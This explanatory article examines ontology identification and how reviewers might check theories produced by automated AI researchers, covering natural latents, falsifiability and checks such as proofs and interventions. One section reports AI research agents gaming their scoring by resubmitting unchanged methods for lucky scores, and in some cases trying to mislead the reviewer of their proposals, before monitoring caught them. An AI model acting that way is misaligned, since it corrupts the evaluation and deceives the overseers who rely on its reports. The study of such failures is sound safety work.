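# Signs of unfalsifiable conceptual output from automated ontology researchers

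## What is ontology identification, and what would an automated researcher produce?

In AI research, an ontology is the set of things and categories that a person or an AI system uses to model the world. Ontology identification is the problem of finding what in an AI system's ontology corresponds to a given human concept. People state goals in their own terms, such as "keep the diamond safe", but a trained model makes predictions using concepts that nobody chose and that may not include diamonds. A small number of human theorists have done most of the work on this problem so far. An automated ontology researcher would be an AI system that takes over this work, proposing and defending theories of how human concepts relate to a model's internals. It is hard to say whether anyone should believe those theories, because the field has no correctness criterion, meaning an agreed test for distinguishing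 right answers from wrong ones.

### A model with no diamond in it

The usual example comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021). An AI system runs the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and actuators that guards a diamond. The system relies on a predictor, a learned model that takes the camera footage so far and a candidate sequence of actions, and outputs what the camera will show next. The system searches through many sequences and carries out one whose predicted footage human evaluators would approve. Many of the sequences are far too complicated for a person to follow, so people judge the footage instead. But the footage can look fine when the diamond is gone, for example if there is a fake on the pedestal or a picture in front of the lens.

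The predictor must have taken the tampering into account somewhere, or it could not have predicted the footage. To extract that information, Christiano and colleagues attach a second output to the predictor, called the reporter, and train it to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. They train it only on situations simple enough that people are confident of the answer. Two very different reporters do well in that training. A direct translator finds the part of the predictor's computation that represents the diamond and reports its state. A human simulator works out what a person watching the footage would believe and reports that. The two give the same answers on every easy case, but when the camera shows a diamond and the pedestal is empty, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone and the human simulator reports that it is still there.

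To favour the direct translator, someone has to know which part of the computation represents the diamond. Christiano and colleagues model both the person and the AI system as reasoning with a Bayes net, a network of variables in which arrows mark what depends on what. The person's net has a node for the diamond. In the worst case, the AI's net, which training selected only because it predicts well, "may simply throw away all of those familiar nodes". Or it may keep them but change their meaning, which is as bad, or worse if nobody notices. The diamond is still a real object in the room, but the AI's net has no single node for it, only (say) many variables whose joint pattern differs between a room with a diamond and a room without one.

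Christiano and colleagues raise the hope that a person who studied such a net for long enough might spot the right correspondence and see it "click into place", but they decline to rely on this. They want a description of *how* people would recognise a correct correspondence for any net they might be given, and they do not have one. That description would be the correctness criterion. The click is only a feeling in the reader, which a well-written but wrong theory can also produce.

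### Where the problem came from

De Blanc (2011) raised this worry before the vault example, in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. He considered an agent that has learned classical physics and aims to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which depends on the movement of atoms. If the agent is instead given a quantum model, in which atoms are not fundamental and may not appear at all, its goal no longer refers to anything. De Blanc called this an ontological crisis.

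De Blanc proposed translating between the two ontologies. A function U assigns a value to every state of the old ontology, and a map φ turns each state of the new ontology into a probability distribution over old states. U∘φ then assigns values to the new states, which gives the agent a usable goal again. To choose φ and a second map in the other direction, de Blanc required that each model be able to simulate the other. Translating a state into the other model, running that model for one step, and translating back should give a result as close as possible to the step the first model would have taken itself. The two models' predicted sensor readings should also agree. He measured closeness with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another.

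De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions, has the goal of standing at the right-hand end, and then discovers that there are five positions. The best of ten runs of a simple search program matched the old ends to the new ends and split the new middle position about evenly between the two old middle ones. Under this mapping, the agent should still go to the right-hand end, which, de Blanc notes, "agrees with our intuitions". He also observed that translating there and back nearly recovers the starting state. But he relied on intuition to judge that the answer was right, which is good enough in a five-position corridor. He called the method ad hoc and said that it would be computationally intractable for large ontologies. Intuition doesn't scale up either, because nobody knows intuitively how to map a billion-parameter network to statements about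 diamonds.

Yudkowsky (2015) introduced the diamond example in *Diamond maximizer*, which asks how to specify a program that would create as much diamond as possible given vast computing power. He picked diamond because its definition looks precise: carbon atoms, each bound to four other carbon atoms. *Ontology identification*, a related article on the alignment wiki Arbital, examines attempts to do this. AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power, weighs every computable hypothesis about its sensory input. Each hypothesis is a program that outputs predictions, and there is no general rule for counting diamonds from the inner workings of an arbitrary program. If the designers restrict the agent to hypotheses about classical atoms, they know exactly where the carbon is, but a different problem arises. In a quantum universe, the simplest remaining hypothesis is a giant computer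 built from classical atoms that simulates quantum physics and feeds the results to the agent's webcam. The agent would then try to increase the amount of diamond in the imagined universe around that computer.

By common sense, the agent should conclude that a carbon atom was "really" a nucleus with six protons all along. *Ontology identification* gives no formula for that step, and it also raises the question of whether carbon-14 counts as carbon once the agent knows about neutrons. Experiments can't settle this, because the answer depends on what the goal was for. A correct answer therefore includes a decision about values, which no measurement of a network could reveal.

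*The Pointers Problem* shifted the focus from physics to what people value. People care mostly about latent things, which they infer rather than observe. In the post's example, an AI system shows someone pictures of two worlds, one of which contains a genocide that the pictures do not draw attention to. The person ranks the worlds about equally, even though they much prefer the one without the genocide, so the ranking does not reflect what they value. Christiano and colleagues cite the pointers problem among the closest forerunners of their own report. The Alignment Research Center's announcement of that report, *ARC's first technical report*, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

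Christiano and colleagues were unsure how bad the mismatch would be. They thought a clean break, such as that between atoms and quantum fields, was unlikely and probably one of the easier cases. They worried more about messy mismatches, in which a person would not recognise the model's categories as abstractions at all. They also found it plausible that large language models mostly use the same concepts as humans. They guessed that ontology identification accounts for 5% to 50% of the remaining difficulty of eliciting latent knowledge.

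The natural abstraction hypothesis is the hopeful view that a wide variety of cognitive systems converge on the same high-level concepts because the structure of the world makes those concepts useful. For example, a diamond stays in one piece when someone moves it and looks much the same from day to day. Any system that has to predict rooms with diamonds in them therefore saves effort by tracking each diamond as one thing, even if nobody taught it the word. If the hypothesis holds for diamonds, the SmartVault's model represents the diamond somewhere and the job is to find that representation; otherwise, there may be nothing to find. Theorists have tried to make the idea exact, for instance with natural latents, which are variables that account for all the dependence between parts of a system and can be recovered from each part alone. Even if the hypothesis is true, researchers would still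 have to work out which variable in the vault's model represents the diamond, and what would show that it does.

### Other things that go by the name

Computer scientists have long "matched ontologies" in a different sense. For example, if two hospitals' databases label the same diseases differently, a program can link the corresponding entries. People wrote both vocabularies, and experts can compile a list of correct links to check the program against. This work has little to do with the internals of trained models.

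"Automated ontology identification" can also mean an algorithm that takes a trained predictor and a limited set of easy questions with human answers, and returns a reporter that handles the harder questions safely. Such an algorithm would solve the problem, but researchers dispute whether one is possible.

An automated ontology researcher is a separate AI system that does the kind of work de Blanc and Christiano have done, producing definitions, theorems, toy examples and arguments. It might one day propose the algorithm just described, and people would then have to decide whether to trust the proposal.

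### How people judge different kinds of research

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. In the easiest domains, people judge the work mostly by whether a clear metric improves, such as a language model's error in predicting internet text. What he calls normal science requires more discretion, because someone has to decide whether an experiment was informative and how to interpret it. But data and mathematics still constrain the answer, and humans have a strong record there. In conceptual research, neither experiments nor formal proofs settle the questions, so people judge the work mainly by thinking and arguing about it. Carlsmith's main examples are philosophy, futurism and some political debate, where disagreements last a very long time.

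Carlsmith calls research "conceptual" based on the checks available for it, regardless of how much conceptual talent the work takes. He counts the agenda of eliciting latent knowledge as conceptual research but not relativity, which was a conceptual breakthrough, because predictions and mathematics could test it.

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, draws a related distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, have clear evaluation criteria, while fuzzy tasks do not. Many fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. For example, anyone can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, even if nobody can write down the rule. The dangerous ones are hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, where human judgement is also systematically flawed. The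 paper's historical example is the luminiferous aether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed to carry light. Physicists recovered from this mistake because they could run the Michelson–Morley experiment and build on its result. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers may not get the same chance to iterate, since the observation that exposes a mistake could be the behaviour of a dangerous system already in use.

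Ontology identification spans these categories. A proof that some variable is unique under stated conditions is as crisp as any other proof, and a search for such variables in a small network is ordinary experimental work. Neither establishes the central claim they are meant to support, that a particular variable represents the diamond in a model whose plans people cannot follow. The vault example also shows why human judgement of this claim fails systematically, since good enough tampering misleads every evaluator in the same direction. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) gives eliciting latent knowledge as an example of a hard-to-supervise task, and the central claim of ontology identification seems to belong in the same category.

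Carlsmith gives some reasons to be less pessimistic. Conceptual questions sometimes become empirical as AI systems improve, as has already happened with parts of the debate about deceptive AI. He expects automated experimental research to help people get better at evaluating other kinds of work. And analytic philosophers agree fairly well on what counts as a strong argument, even when they disagree about the conclusion. However, an AI system could meet that shared standard with a competent defence of a false theory.

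Bowkis and colleagues also warn that AI-generated solutions may rest on concepts or ontologies alien to humans, so that people cannot follow the argument. In most alignment research this is a concern about the late stages of automation, but in ontology identification it is almost part of the task, because a theory of an unfamiliar ontology may need unfamiliar terms. A reviewer who finds the result baffling cannot tell from that alone whether it is deep or empty. Training on human approval is enough to cause this problem, even without scheming (the covert and strategic pursuit of a hidden objective), because the errors that survive training are the ones human judges miss.

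### What automated researchers had done by late 2026

By late 2026, automated alignment research had made real progress on problems where results can be scored. The clearest case is the August 2026 study by Chen and colleagues, which covered ten known failures of language models, including deception, sycophancy (giving way to a user's mistaken belief), jailbreaks and reward hacking. For each failure, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 searched for a training method that reduces it in a small open-weight model.

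An agent read a survey of the literature and a shared leaderboard, chose a method, and wrote it up as a mini-paper. A monitor checked that the code followed rules such as not using benchmark data and not imitating a stronger model. The agent could then train the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and a separate program scored the result. The cycle repeated for up to 48 hours. On each of three to five benchmarks, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved, (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline), and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares. A geometric mean is lower when results are uneven, and a method that made no progress on one of the benchmarks scored zero overall. Methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities did not count.

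Scores rose on all ten failures. The top method on each leaderboard also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents never saw, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety contributed 30 ideas on seven of the failures, with up to eight hours for each idea. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of search. Starting the agents from the human ideas did not improve the results.

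Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the human comparison is weaker than it sounds. The researchers submitted an idea once and could not revise it, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, which biases it upwards. The result on unseen benchmarks is more impressive, as is a smaller trial in which Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a somewhat more capable model, and raised its score on an alignment audit to 65%. The released version, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

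The agents also cheated occasionally. Monitoring flagged 39 of 1,601 methods. In 26 of these, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method hoping for a lucky score, and in eight it had tried to mislead the reviewer of its proposal. No flagged method became a reported result.

None of this settles much about ontology identification. Chen and colleagues write that their results "may not generalize to open-ended, hard-to-supervise research", and the study's design shows why. Each agent finished its mini-paper before it had any results, and then received a score that could count against the paper. An automated ontology researcher would produce the mini-paper, but no score would test its central claim. One of the study's minor findings shows why the scores mattered. The agents' methods grew more complicated as a run went on, and the later, more complicated methods scored higher. But among methods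 from the same stage of a run, the link between complexity and score weakened or even reversed. Without the scores, a reader would have seen a series of increasingly elaborate papers and might well have taken the elaboration for progress.

Existing work on natural abstractions gives an idea of what an automated researcher would produce. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, an entry in a survey of AI safety research, estimates that the agenda has between one and ten full-time researchers and lists eight outputs, all under human names. The list is a selection, and readers can't tell from a byline how much an AI system drafted, so we can't conclude that nobody has tried to automate the work. The titles include *Condensation: a theory of concepts*, *Natural Latents* and *Factored space models*. These are frameworks, sets of definitions and claims offered as a general account of a subject.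 A language model can write documents of that form quickly and in large numbers.

AI systems have barely begun to do this kind of research, so any warning signs are hypotheses. Support for them has to come from human work on natural abstractions, from AI agents on other tasks, such as those of Chen and colleagues, and from the philosophy of science. Four signs seem worth examining. The first is that researchers keep producing new general accounts of what a concept is, and none of them replaces an older one. The second is that when someone produces a counterexample, researchers save the claim by changing what "natural" or "diamond" means without acknowledging the change. The third is that a theory makes no predictions. Such a theory is unfalsifiable because it rules out no possible observation, so it fits whatever anyone might find inside a network. The fourth is that readers grow more confident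 in a theory although nobody has tested anything new.

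## Which parts of a proposed answer can be checked?

The four signs matter because readers can't test a theory's central claim, that a given part of a model represents the diamond. But a proposed answer usually contains several other claims, and people already know how to check some of them.

Suppose an automated ontology researcher reports that a pattern in the SmartVault predictor's activations is the predictor's diamond. The report might include a theorem about patterns of this kind, a comparison with other networks, an experiment in which changing the pattern changes the predicted footage, and examples of what the pattern responds to. Reviewers could check the theorem by formal proof, the comparison by whether the systems agree, the experiment by whether it succeeds in predicting or steering the model, and the examples by whether people recognize what they show.

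One wrong answer worth keeping in mind throughout is that the pattern only tracks whether the footage will *show* a diamond. A check that can't distinguish the diamond's presence from its appearance in the footage can't be the missing criterion.

Most of the evidence about these checks comes from human work on natural abstractions. The evidence about formal proof also includes a large batch of recent mathematics by an AI system.

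### What makes a variable a natural latent

The most developed formal results concern natural latents. Take two parts of a system, X1 and X2 (two regions of a room, say, or two different minutes of footage), and a variable L that might summarise what they have in common. L is a natural latent if these three quantities are zero, and an approximate one if they are all near zero:

- I(X1;X2|L)
- I(L;X1|X2)
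- I(L;X2|X1)

I(A;B|C) is the conditional mutual information, the number of bits someone learns about B from A if they already know C. If I(X1;X2|L) is zero, L accounts for all the dependence between the two parts. Theorists call this mediation. If I(L;X2|X1) and I(L;X1|X2) are both zero, someone who has examined one part learns nothing more about L from the other. This is called redundancy, or recovery from each part alone. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is a standard example. Someone can find the temperature from any sizeable chunk of the gas, and once they know it, the molecules in one chunk give them almost no information about the molecules in a distant one.

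Two small cases show how the conditions work. In the first, a fair coin toss sets a bit B, X1 and X2 each contain B plus some private noise, and L = B. Once B is known, only the private noise is left in either part, so I(X1;X2|B) = 0. Because each part contains B, the other part adds no information about it. The remaining two quantities are therefore also zero, and B meets the conditions exactly.

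In the second case, X1 and X2 are each a copy of the bit with an independent 10% chance of error. The bit still explains the dependence, because the errors have nothing to do with each other, and I(X1;X2|B) is again zero. But recovery fails. Someone who sees only X2 has a 10% chance of guessing B wrong, which amounts to 0.469 bits of uncertainty. If they then look at X1, the copies agree 82% of the time and the chance of error falls to about 1.2%. The other 18% of the time the copies disagree, and the observer can only guess. On average, 0.258 bits of uncertainty remain, so:

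I(B;X1|X2) = 0.469 − 0.258 ≈ 0.21 bits

By symmetry, I(B;X2|X1) is the same. No other variable passes exactly either. Every combination of the two copies can occur, so any variable that can be determined with certainty from either copy alone must be a constant, and a constant explains none of the 0.32 bits of dependence between them.

Repetition helps a lot. If each part contains five noisy copies, someone who sees one part has only about 0.04 bits of uncertainty left about B. Many pieces of a large object carry the same information, so large objects are the promising cases.

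### What the 2025 theorem proves

John Wentworth has developed most of the theory of natural abstractions. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) work out when one agent's concept must be translatable into another's. They use a stricter version of redundancy, which requires the uncertainty about L that remains after seeing either part alone, H(L|X1) or H(L|X2), to be small. The noisy copies miss this requirement by 0.47 bits, compared with 0.21 under the weaker version.

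The stricter version is needed because a bad answer can score zero on all three quantities above. For example, if an answer pairs the shared bit B with the result of an unrelated coin toss, all three quantities stay at zero because neither part reveals anything about the toss. The pair fails the stricter version by a full bit, as it should, since nobody else's model would contain that toss.

The paper's two agents are Alice and Bob. For ontology identification, we can think of Alice as a person with a concept of a diamond and Bob as a trained model. The theorem has three assumptions:

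- Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to X1 and X2.
- They agree on how to divide what they observe into X1 and X2.
- Each agent's own latent variable mediates between the two parts.

Under these assumptions, Alice can guarantee that her variable is a function of whatever variable Bob uses, if and only if hers is a natural latent.

The proof is short. X1 and X2 are independent given Bob's variable, so everything they share has to pass through it. If Alice's variable can be recovered from each of them alone, it is part of what they share, so Bob's variable must determine it. For the other direction, Wentworth and Lorell note that Bob could use X1 as his variable, since X1 trivially mediates between X1 and X2. Alice's guarantee has to cover that choice, so X1 must determine her variable. The same goes for X2.

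The result also holds approximately. If mediation is off by ε₁ bits and redundancy by ε₂, someone who knows Bob's variable has at most ε₁ + 2ε₂ bits of uncertainty about Alice's. In the paper's worked example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes the median (whether heads or tails came up more often), and flips it another 1,000 times. The second batch nearly always reveals the median of the first unless the coin is close to fair, and on average 0.058 bits of uncertainty remain. By the theorem, the coin's bias then determines the median to within about 0.12 bits.

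Anyone with the right training can check this proof, and claims in this field sometimes fail formal checks. Wentworth had hoped to prove that abstractions give rise to the exponential family, a mathematically convenient class of probability distributions. He later told three reviewers of his work that the proof was wrong and that he thought there was an 80% chance that the whole statement was false.

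However, the guarantee requires so little of Bob that he can use the raw data as his "concept". A model that merely stored the footage would count as having a variable that determines whether the footage shows a diamond, which doesn't help someone find where a large network represents the diamond. The assumption of equal probabilities also fits the SmartVault poorly, because the predictor is useful when it predicts things that people don't. Wentworth and Lorell let the agents disagree about other observations, but their guarantee covers only the parts of the world on which the agents' predictions match.

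### From the theorem to the concept

Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023) reviewed the theory and set out its gaps in *Natural Abstractions: Key Claims, Theorems, and Critiques*. Wentworth replied to their objections, and the 2025 paper deals with some of them.

One objection is that the definitions depend on how someone divides the world into variables. Chan, Lang and Jenner describe two particles whose positions are either both positive or both negative. Each particle's position reveals which side they are on, so that information is redundant. But physicists often describe the same physical system by the particles' centre of mass and the displacement between them, which amounts to rotating the axes. Then only the centre of mass reveals the side, so the information is no longer redundant. If each particle's position is normally distributed around +3 or −3 with the same spread, the centre of mass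 and the displacement are exactly independent, and the only natural latent is a constant.

Wentworth replied that physical interactions are local, and that this strongly favours dividing the world into neighbouring patches. On his view, it makes no sense to use variables that mix the states of five patches far apart, and how someone describes the inside of each patch doesn't matter. One reviewer was unconvinced, because a centre of mass plus displacements seems a reasonable way to describe a large number of particles, and many small local changes of description can add up to a global one. The 2025 paper doesn't resolve this, since it assumes that the agents can agree on a division.

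In the SmartVault example, the result depends on how the parts X1 and X2 are chosen. Suppose they are two minutes of footage, recorded with a picture of the diamond in front of the lens. An observer can recover the diamond's appearance from either minute, but neither reveals whether the real diamond is there, so the conditions favour the wrong answer. If X1 and X2 were instead two independent inspections of the pedestal, the conditions would favour the diamond, and its appearance on camera would fail them. To choose the parts well, someone must already know that they want the diamond and not a picture of it.

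Chan, Lang and Jenner also object that information theory ignores how a system encodes its information. Their extreme example is a one-way permutation, a scrambling that is easy to carry out and reversible in principle, but practically impossible to undo. The scrambled version of a message has the maximum possible mutual information with the original, so a network that stored the diamond's state in scrambled form would count as having the concept, even though nobody could read it out. When people hope that AI systems share our concepts, they mean that translation would be reasonably easy, and there is not yet a way to express that in the theory. Wentworth agreed completely and said that encoding had become his main line of work. The 2025 theorem still establishes only that a function from Bob's variable to Alice's exists, and places no limit on how hard it is to compute.

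There has been more progress on finite cases. Wentworth's earlier telephone theorem concerns information that passes along a chain of variables, as in the children's game. Infinitely far down the chain, information is either perfectly conserved or completely lost, but the theorem does not establish this at any finite distance. Chan, Lang and Jenner point out that most useful concepts belong to the finite cases. For example, the speed of a rotating gear matters to someone standing a few feet away but is irrelevant in another galaxy. Wentworth accepted this and later admitted that finite cases had proved harder than he expected. The 2025 error bounds largely answer the objection for translation, although they get worse as the number of parts grows. For 1,000 rolls of a die, Wentworth and Lorell recommend treating the rolls as two parts of 500.

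Finally, some of the most important claims had no theorem behind them, including the claims that training or evolution selects for natural abstractions and that these come as separate concepts. Chan, Lang and Jenner consider a system that tracks a gear's rotational speed ω and its temperature T, and another that tracks only some mixture aω + bT. Speed and temperature seem natural to people, while arbitrary mixtures of them don't, but the mathematics describes all the redundant information without dividing it into separate concepts.

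This is still true of natural latents. If the pair (ω, T) is a natural latent, so is (ω + T, ω − T), since each pair determines the other. A natural latent for two views of the vault would include everything the views share, such as the lighting, and the definition doesn't specify which part is the diamond. Wentworth broadly agreed that theoretical support was missing, and said he had been overexcited when he called one of the claims "basically proven". On convergence, he and Lorell now argue that systems with limited bandwidth will often use natural latents, but they offer this as an intuition.

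### What a proof checker adds

A proof is worth more when people already agree on what its terms mean, as they mostly do in mathematics. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, produced largely by an unreleased model. OpenAI's announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, came with formal proofs of some results in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the problems and solutions to special cases of another 27%. A complete Lean proof accompanied 42% of the results.

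People soon found errors, and OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces the withdrawals to a sign error that invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, the company said its own audit had found the problems and that it had published about half the results without full verification.

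Outside experts had checked only a small part of the release. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that the number theorist Kevin Buzzard looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and found seven of them relevant and only one with a Lean proof. Infobae's later *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) still puts the share of the release with Lean proofs at about 42%. In it, Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones, and he worries about the majority that have no Lean proof.

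Readers of a Lean proof don't have to trust the author's reasoning, but they still have to check that the formal statement matches the intended claim. For example, if the formal version of a claim about prime numbers accidentally counts 1 as prime, Lean can certify the proof, but the theorem is about a slightly different set of numbers. On 10 October, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that OpenAI's formal statements matched the original problems. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* adds that mathematicians must judge a result's assumptions and significance.

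In mathematics, this remaining work is manageable. The original problem is usually on record in terms that specialists have used for years, so they can compare the two statements line by line. Formalisation can also be quick. OpenAI said that its model spent 88 hours on its proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns fluid flow, and that formalising and verifying it took another 17. But formal proofs do not automatically keep up with the number of results. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, a company blog post, a smaller release in August had a Lean proof for each of its ten results. OpenAI has said that it will keep adding formal proofs to the October release.

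An automated ontology researcher could benefit from using the same tools. A Lean proof of Wentworth and Lorell's theorem would rule out mistakes in the derivation. But there is no accepted formal definition of "the model's diamond" to compare the theorem's terms with, so a reviewer can't check those terms the way Buzzard can for a theorem about primes. Infobae reports that some mathematicians suspect OpenAI's model posed some of its own problems. An AI system that both chooses the definitions and proves the theorems can choose definitions that make good theorems easy to prove, and every proof will still pass the formal check.

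### Agreement between systems

A pattern that appears in many independently trained systems probably isn't an accident of one training run. Chan, Lang and Jenner found mixed evidence on whether separately trained networks share such patterns. Different image-recognition networks often develop similar circuits and learn to classify examples in a similar order, and researchers can often align the internal representations of different networks. But a 2014 study found features that appeared in one network and not in others, and separate training runs of the language model BERT generalised differently. Small networks that learned to combine the elements of a mathematical group ended up with different representations, even when they had the same architecture and received the training data in the same order.

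Biology looks similar. Flies, pigeons, turtles and macaques all have neurons that respond to edges at a particular angle, but only some animals have these neurons arranged in pinwheels in the visual cortex.

Wentworth and Lorell are more optimistic. They cite the success of merging separately trained networks, and more recent work suggesting that modern networks largely converge on common representations, and conclude that convergence is largely the default. These results are decent evidence that networks resemble each other overall, and they make the natural abstraction hypothesis more plausible, but they are much weaker evidence about any particular concept. The method of comparison also matters, because if it allows arbitrary recoding, a network would match a scrambled copy of itself.

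Agreement between networks also does little to exclude the wrong answer about the vault. Every network that learns to predict the footage has to track whether the footage will show a diamond. If a hundred networks share a pattern, it might represent the diamond or only the diamond's appearance, and training more networks on the same footage won't help determine which.

### Predicting and steering a model

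Interventions are more informative than correlations. If a pattern represents the diamond, overwriting it with its "no diamond" value should make the predictor forecast an empty pedestal. Researchers can run this experiment, and it could fail. Success would show that the pattern plays a causal role in the model's predictions, which a correlation might not show.

On ordinary footage, the diamond and its appearance would both pass this test, because changing either one changes what the camera shows. Researchers can separate them by staging a case they understand, for example by putting a photograph of the diamond over the lens. Removing the real diamond then doesn't change the footage, so overwriting a true diamond pattern shouldn't change the forecast, but overwriting an appearance pattern still should. Researchers can make this comparison without a complete theory of ontologies.

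The test requires someone to understand what happened to the camera. If the action sequence were too complicated to follow, researchers wouldn't know which forecast a true diamond pattern should produce. They would have to assume that a pattern that behaved correctly in the staged cases means the same thing in other cases.

Researchers also disagree about how far this kind of work will scale. Chan, Lang and Jenner argue that people usually understand a network's inputs, so if they can trace how the network transforms those inputs, they can test hypotheses about what its internal activations mean. Wentworth objected that a neural network is already a circuit with understandable inputs, so if that were enough, there would be no interpretability problem. He thinks the approach has so far worked on small, simple circuits, such as edge detectors in vision networks, but fails in later layers. One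 of the reviewers agreed that larger circuits are difficult but was unsure how a theory of abstraction would help.

### Human recognition

People can also look at what a pattern responds to and say what it is, and their answer can be tested. A researcher can show someone a few inputs that strongly activate the pattern, ask them to name the concept, and then check whether they can predict which new inputs will activate it. Someone who only feels that they understand, the "click" that Christiano and colleagues declined to rely on, will do badly on this test.

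There is some reason to expect this to work. Wentworth and Lorell point out that infants learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must have narrowed down the possible meanings before they hear the word. If AI systems narrow them down in the same way, a few examples might be enough to identify a model's concept too. The assumption that they do is the natural abstraction hypothesis. If it is false, a person's guess could match the pattern on every example they see and then diverge from it in unfamiliar cases. In the vault, the examples would be camera footage, and people who see a series of pictures of diamonds will naturally answer "diamond", even if the pattern only tracks what the camera shows.

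People can also reject answers that are true. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read OpenAI's solution to one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that at a journal "it would have gone straight into the bin". Infobae reports that Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. They may be right about the writing, but an unreadable proof can still be valid. If the result has a Lean proof, and the formal statement is the right one, mathematicians can accept it before anyone understands the argument. Reviewers can't check an unreadable theory of a model's ontology this way. If they reject it, they may discard a correct answer. If they ask for a more readable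 version, the AI system may give them one that is easier to believe but no more likely to be true.

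## When does a claim about natural abstractions make no testable prediction?

A reviewer can understand a theory and still have nothing to check, because the theory rules nothing out. The natural abstraction hypothesis is a good case to study because a critic has asked its defenders what would refute it, and several have answered. Everyone in that debate appears to be human, so the evidence about this warning sign comes from human work on natural abstractions, experiments on neural networks, and the philosophy of science.

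### What it takes to refute a theory

Karl Popper held that a claim is scientific only if it is falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would count against it. His model case was Einstein's general relativity, which predicted that starlight passing the edge of the sun would bend by about 1.75 arcseconds, twice the figure calculated from Newton's theory. Astronomers who measured the bending during the 1919 eclipse could have found a different figure. Popper contrasted this with Alfred Adler's psychology, which explained behaviour by feelings of inferiority. In Adler's theory, a man who pushed a child into the water to drown it needed to prove to himself that he dared to commit a crime, and a man who jumped in to save the child needed to prove to himself that he dared to attempt the rescue. Because the theory fitted both cases, neither could support it.

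Pierre Duhem, and later W. V. O. Quine, pointed out that a hypothesis seldom predicts anything by itself. It also needs auxiliary assumptions about the instruments and the surrounding conditions, so a failed prediction shows that at least one of the hypothesis and the assumptions is false, but not which. In the 1840s, Uranus was not moving as Newton's theory predicted. Astronomers kept the theory and gave up the assumption that they knew of every planet, and in 1846 they found Neptune close to where Urbain Le Verrier had calculated it must be. Le Verrier later tried to explain an anomaly in Mercury's orbit the same way, with an unseen planet called Vulcan, but nobody ever found it, and the error turned out to be in Newton's theory.

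Someone testing a theory of the SmartVault's predictor faces the same choice if overwriting the supposed diamond pattern doesn't change the forecast. They could give up the theory, or they could suggest that the network stores a second representation of the diamond somewhere else, which might be true.

Imre Lakatos proposed judging the whole series of revisions instead of a single test. On his account, a research programme has a core that its supporters refuse to give up and auxiliary assumptions that they are willing to adjust. The programme is progressive if the adjustments predict new facts and some of those predictions come true, and degenerating if the adjustments only absorb failures. In The Transmitter's *Must a theory be falsifiable to contribute to good science?*, a discussion among four researchers about theories of the brain, Stephanie Palmer quotes a 1973 broadcast in which Lakatos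 said that "dramatic, unexpected, stunning predictions" are what really count. The prediction of Neptune was one. The suggestion about a second copy of the diamond would also be progressive if the theorist said where the copy was and overwriting both patterns then changed the forecast.

Paul Feyerabend objected that this standard gives no practical advice without a time limit, because a degenerating programme may recover. For example, William Prout suggested in 1815 that every atomic weight is a whole multiple of hydrogen's. Chlorine's atomic weight of about 35.5 counted against this idea for roughly a century, until chemists learned that natural chlorine is a mixture of isotopes with masses close to 35 and 37. Lakatos accepted that scientists may rationally stay with a degenerating programme if they are honest about its record. Careers and grants somewhat limit how long human researchers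 can do this. An AI system could keep producing revisions for as long as someone pays for the computation, so whoever runs it would have to set a limit, such as a number of revisions without a successful new prediction.

Untestable theories may also be worth tolerating while a science is young. In the Transmitter discussion, Cian O'Donnell defends unfalsifiable theories of the brain as mental tools, which are useful if they help someone think of the next experiment. Grace Lindsay asks how anyone could tell in advance which of two such theories will do that. Palmer suggests preferring theories that account for a broad range of known phenomena, though Adler's unfalsifiable psychology would do very well by that standard. David Barack accepts an untestable theory if it comes with a part that makes testable predictions.

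Ontology identification is younger than neuroscience and deserves some of the same tolerance. It is hard to deny that the world contains regularities that make prediction easier, and thinking about them may well lead to good experiments. But the natural abstraction hypothesis also claims that a wide variety of systems converge on the same regularities, and critics are entitled to ask what we would observe if they didn't.

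### Four excuses for a counterexample

The November 2024 forum post *Abstractions are not Natural* asks when a defender of natural abstractions would accept two systems that don't share a concept as a refutation. The worry is that the defender can always blame the mismatch on some difference between the systems.

If one system sees through a colour camera and the other through a black-and-white camera, only the first will form a concept of blue, and someone defending a claim about natural abstractions can attribute the difference to their senses. People on North Sentinel Island, who avoid contact with outsiders, presumably have no concept of a laptop, which the defender can explain by their environment.

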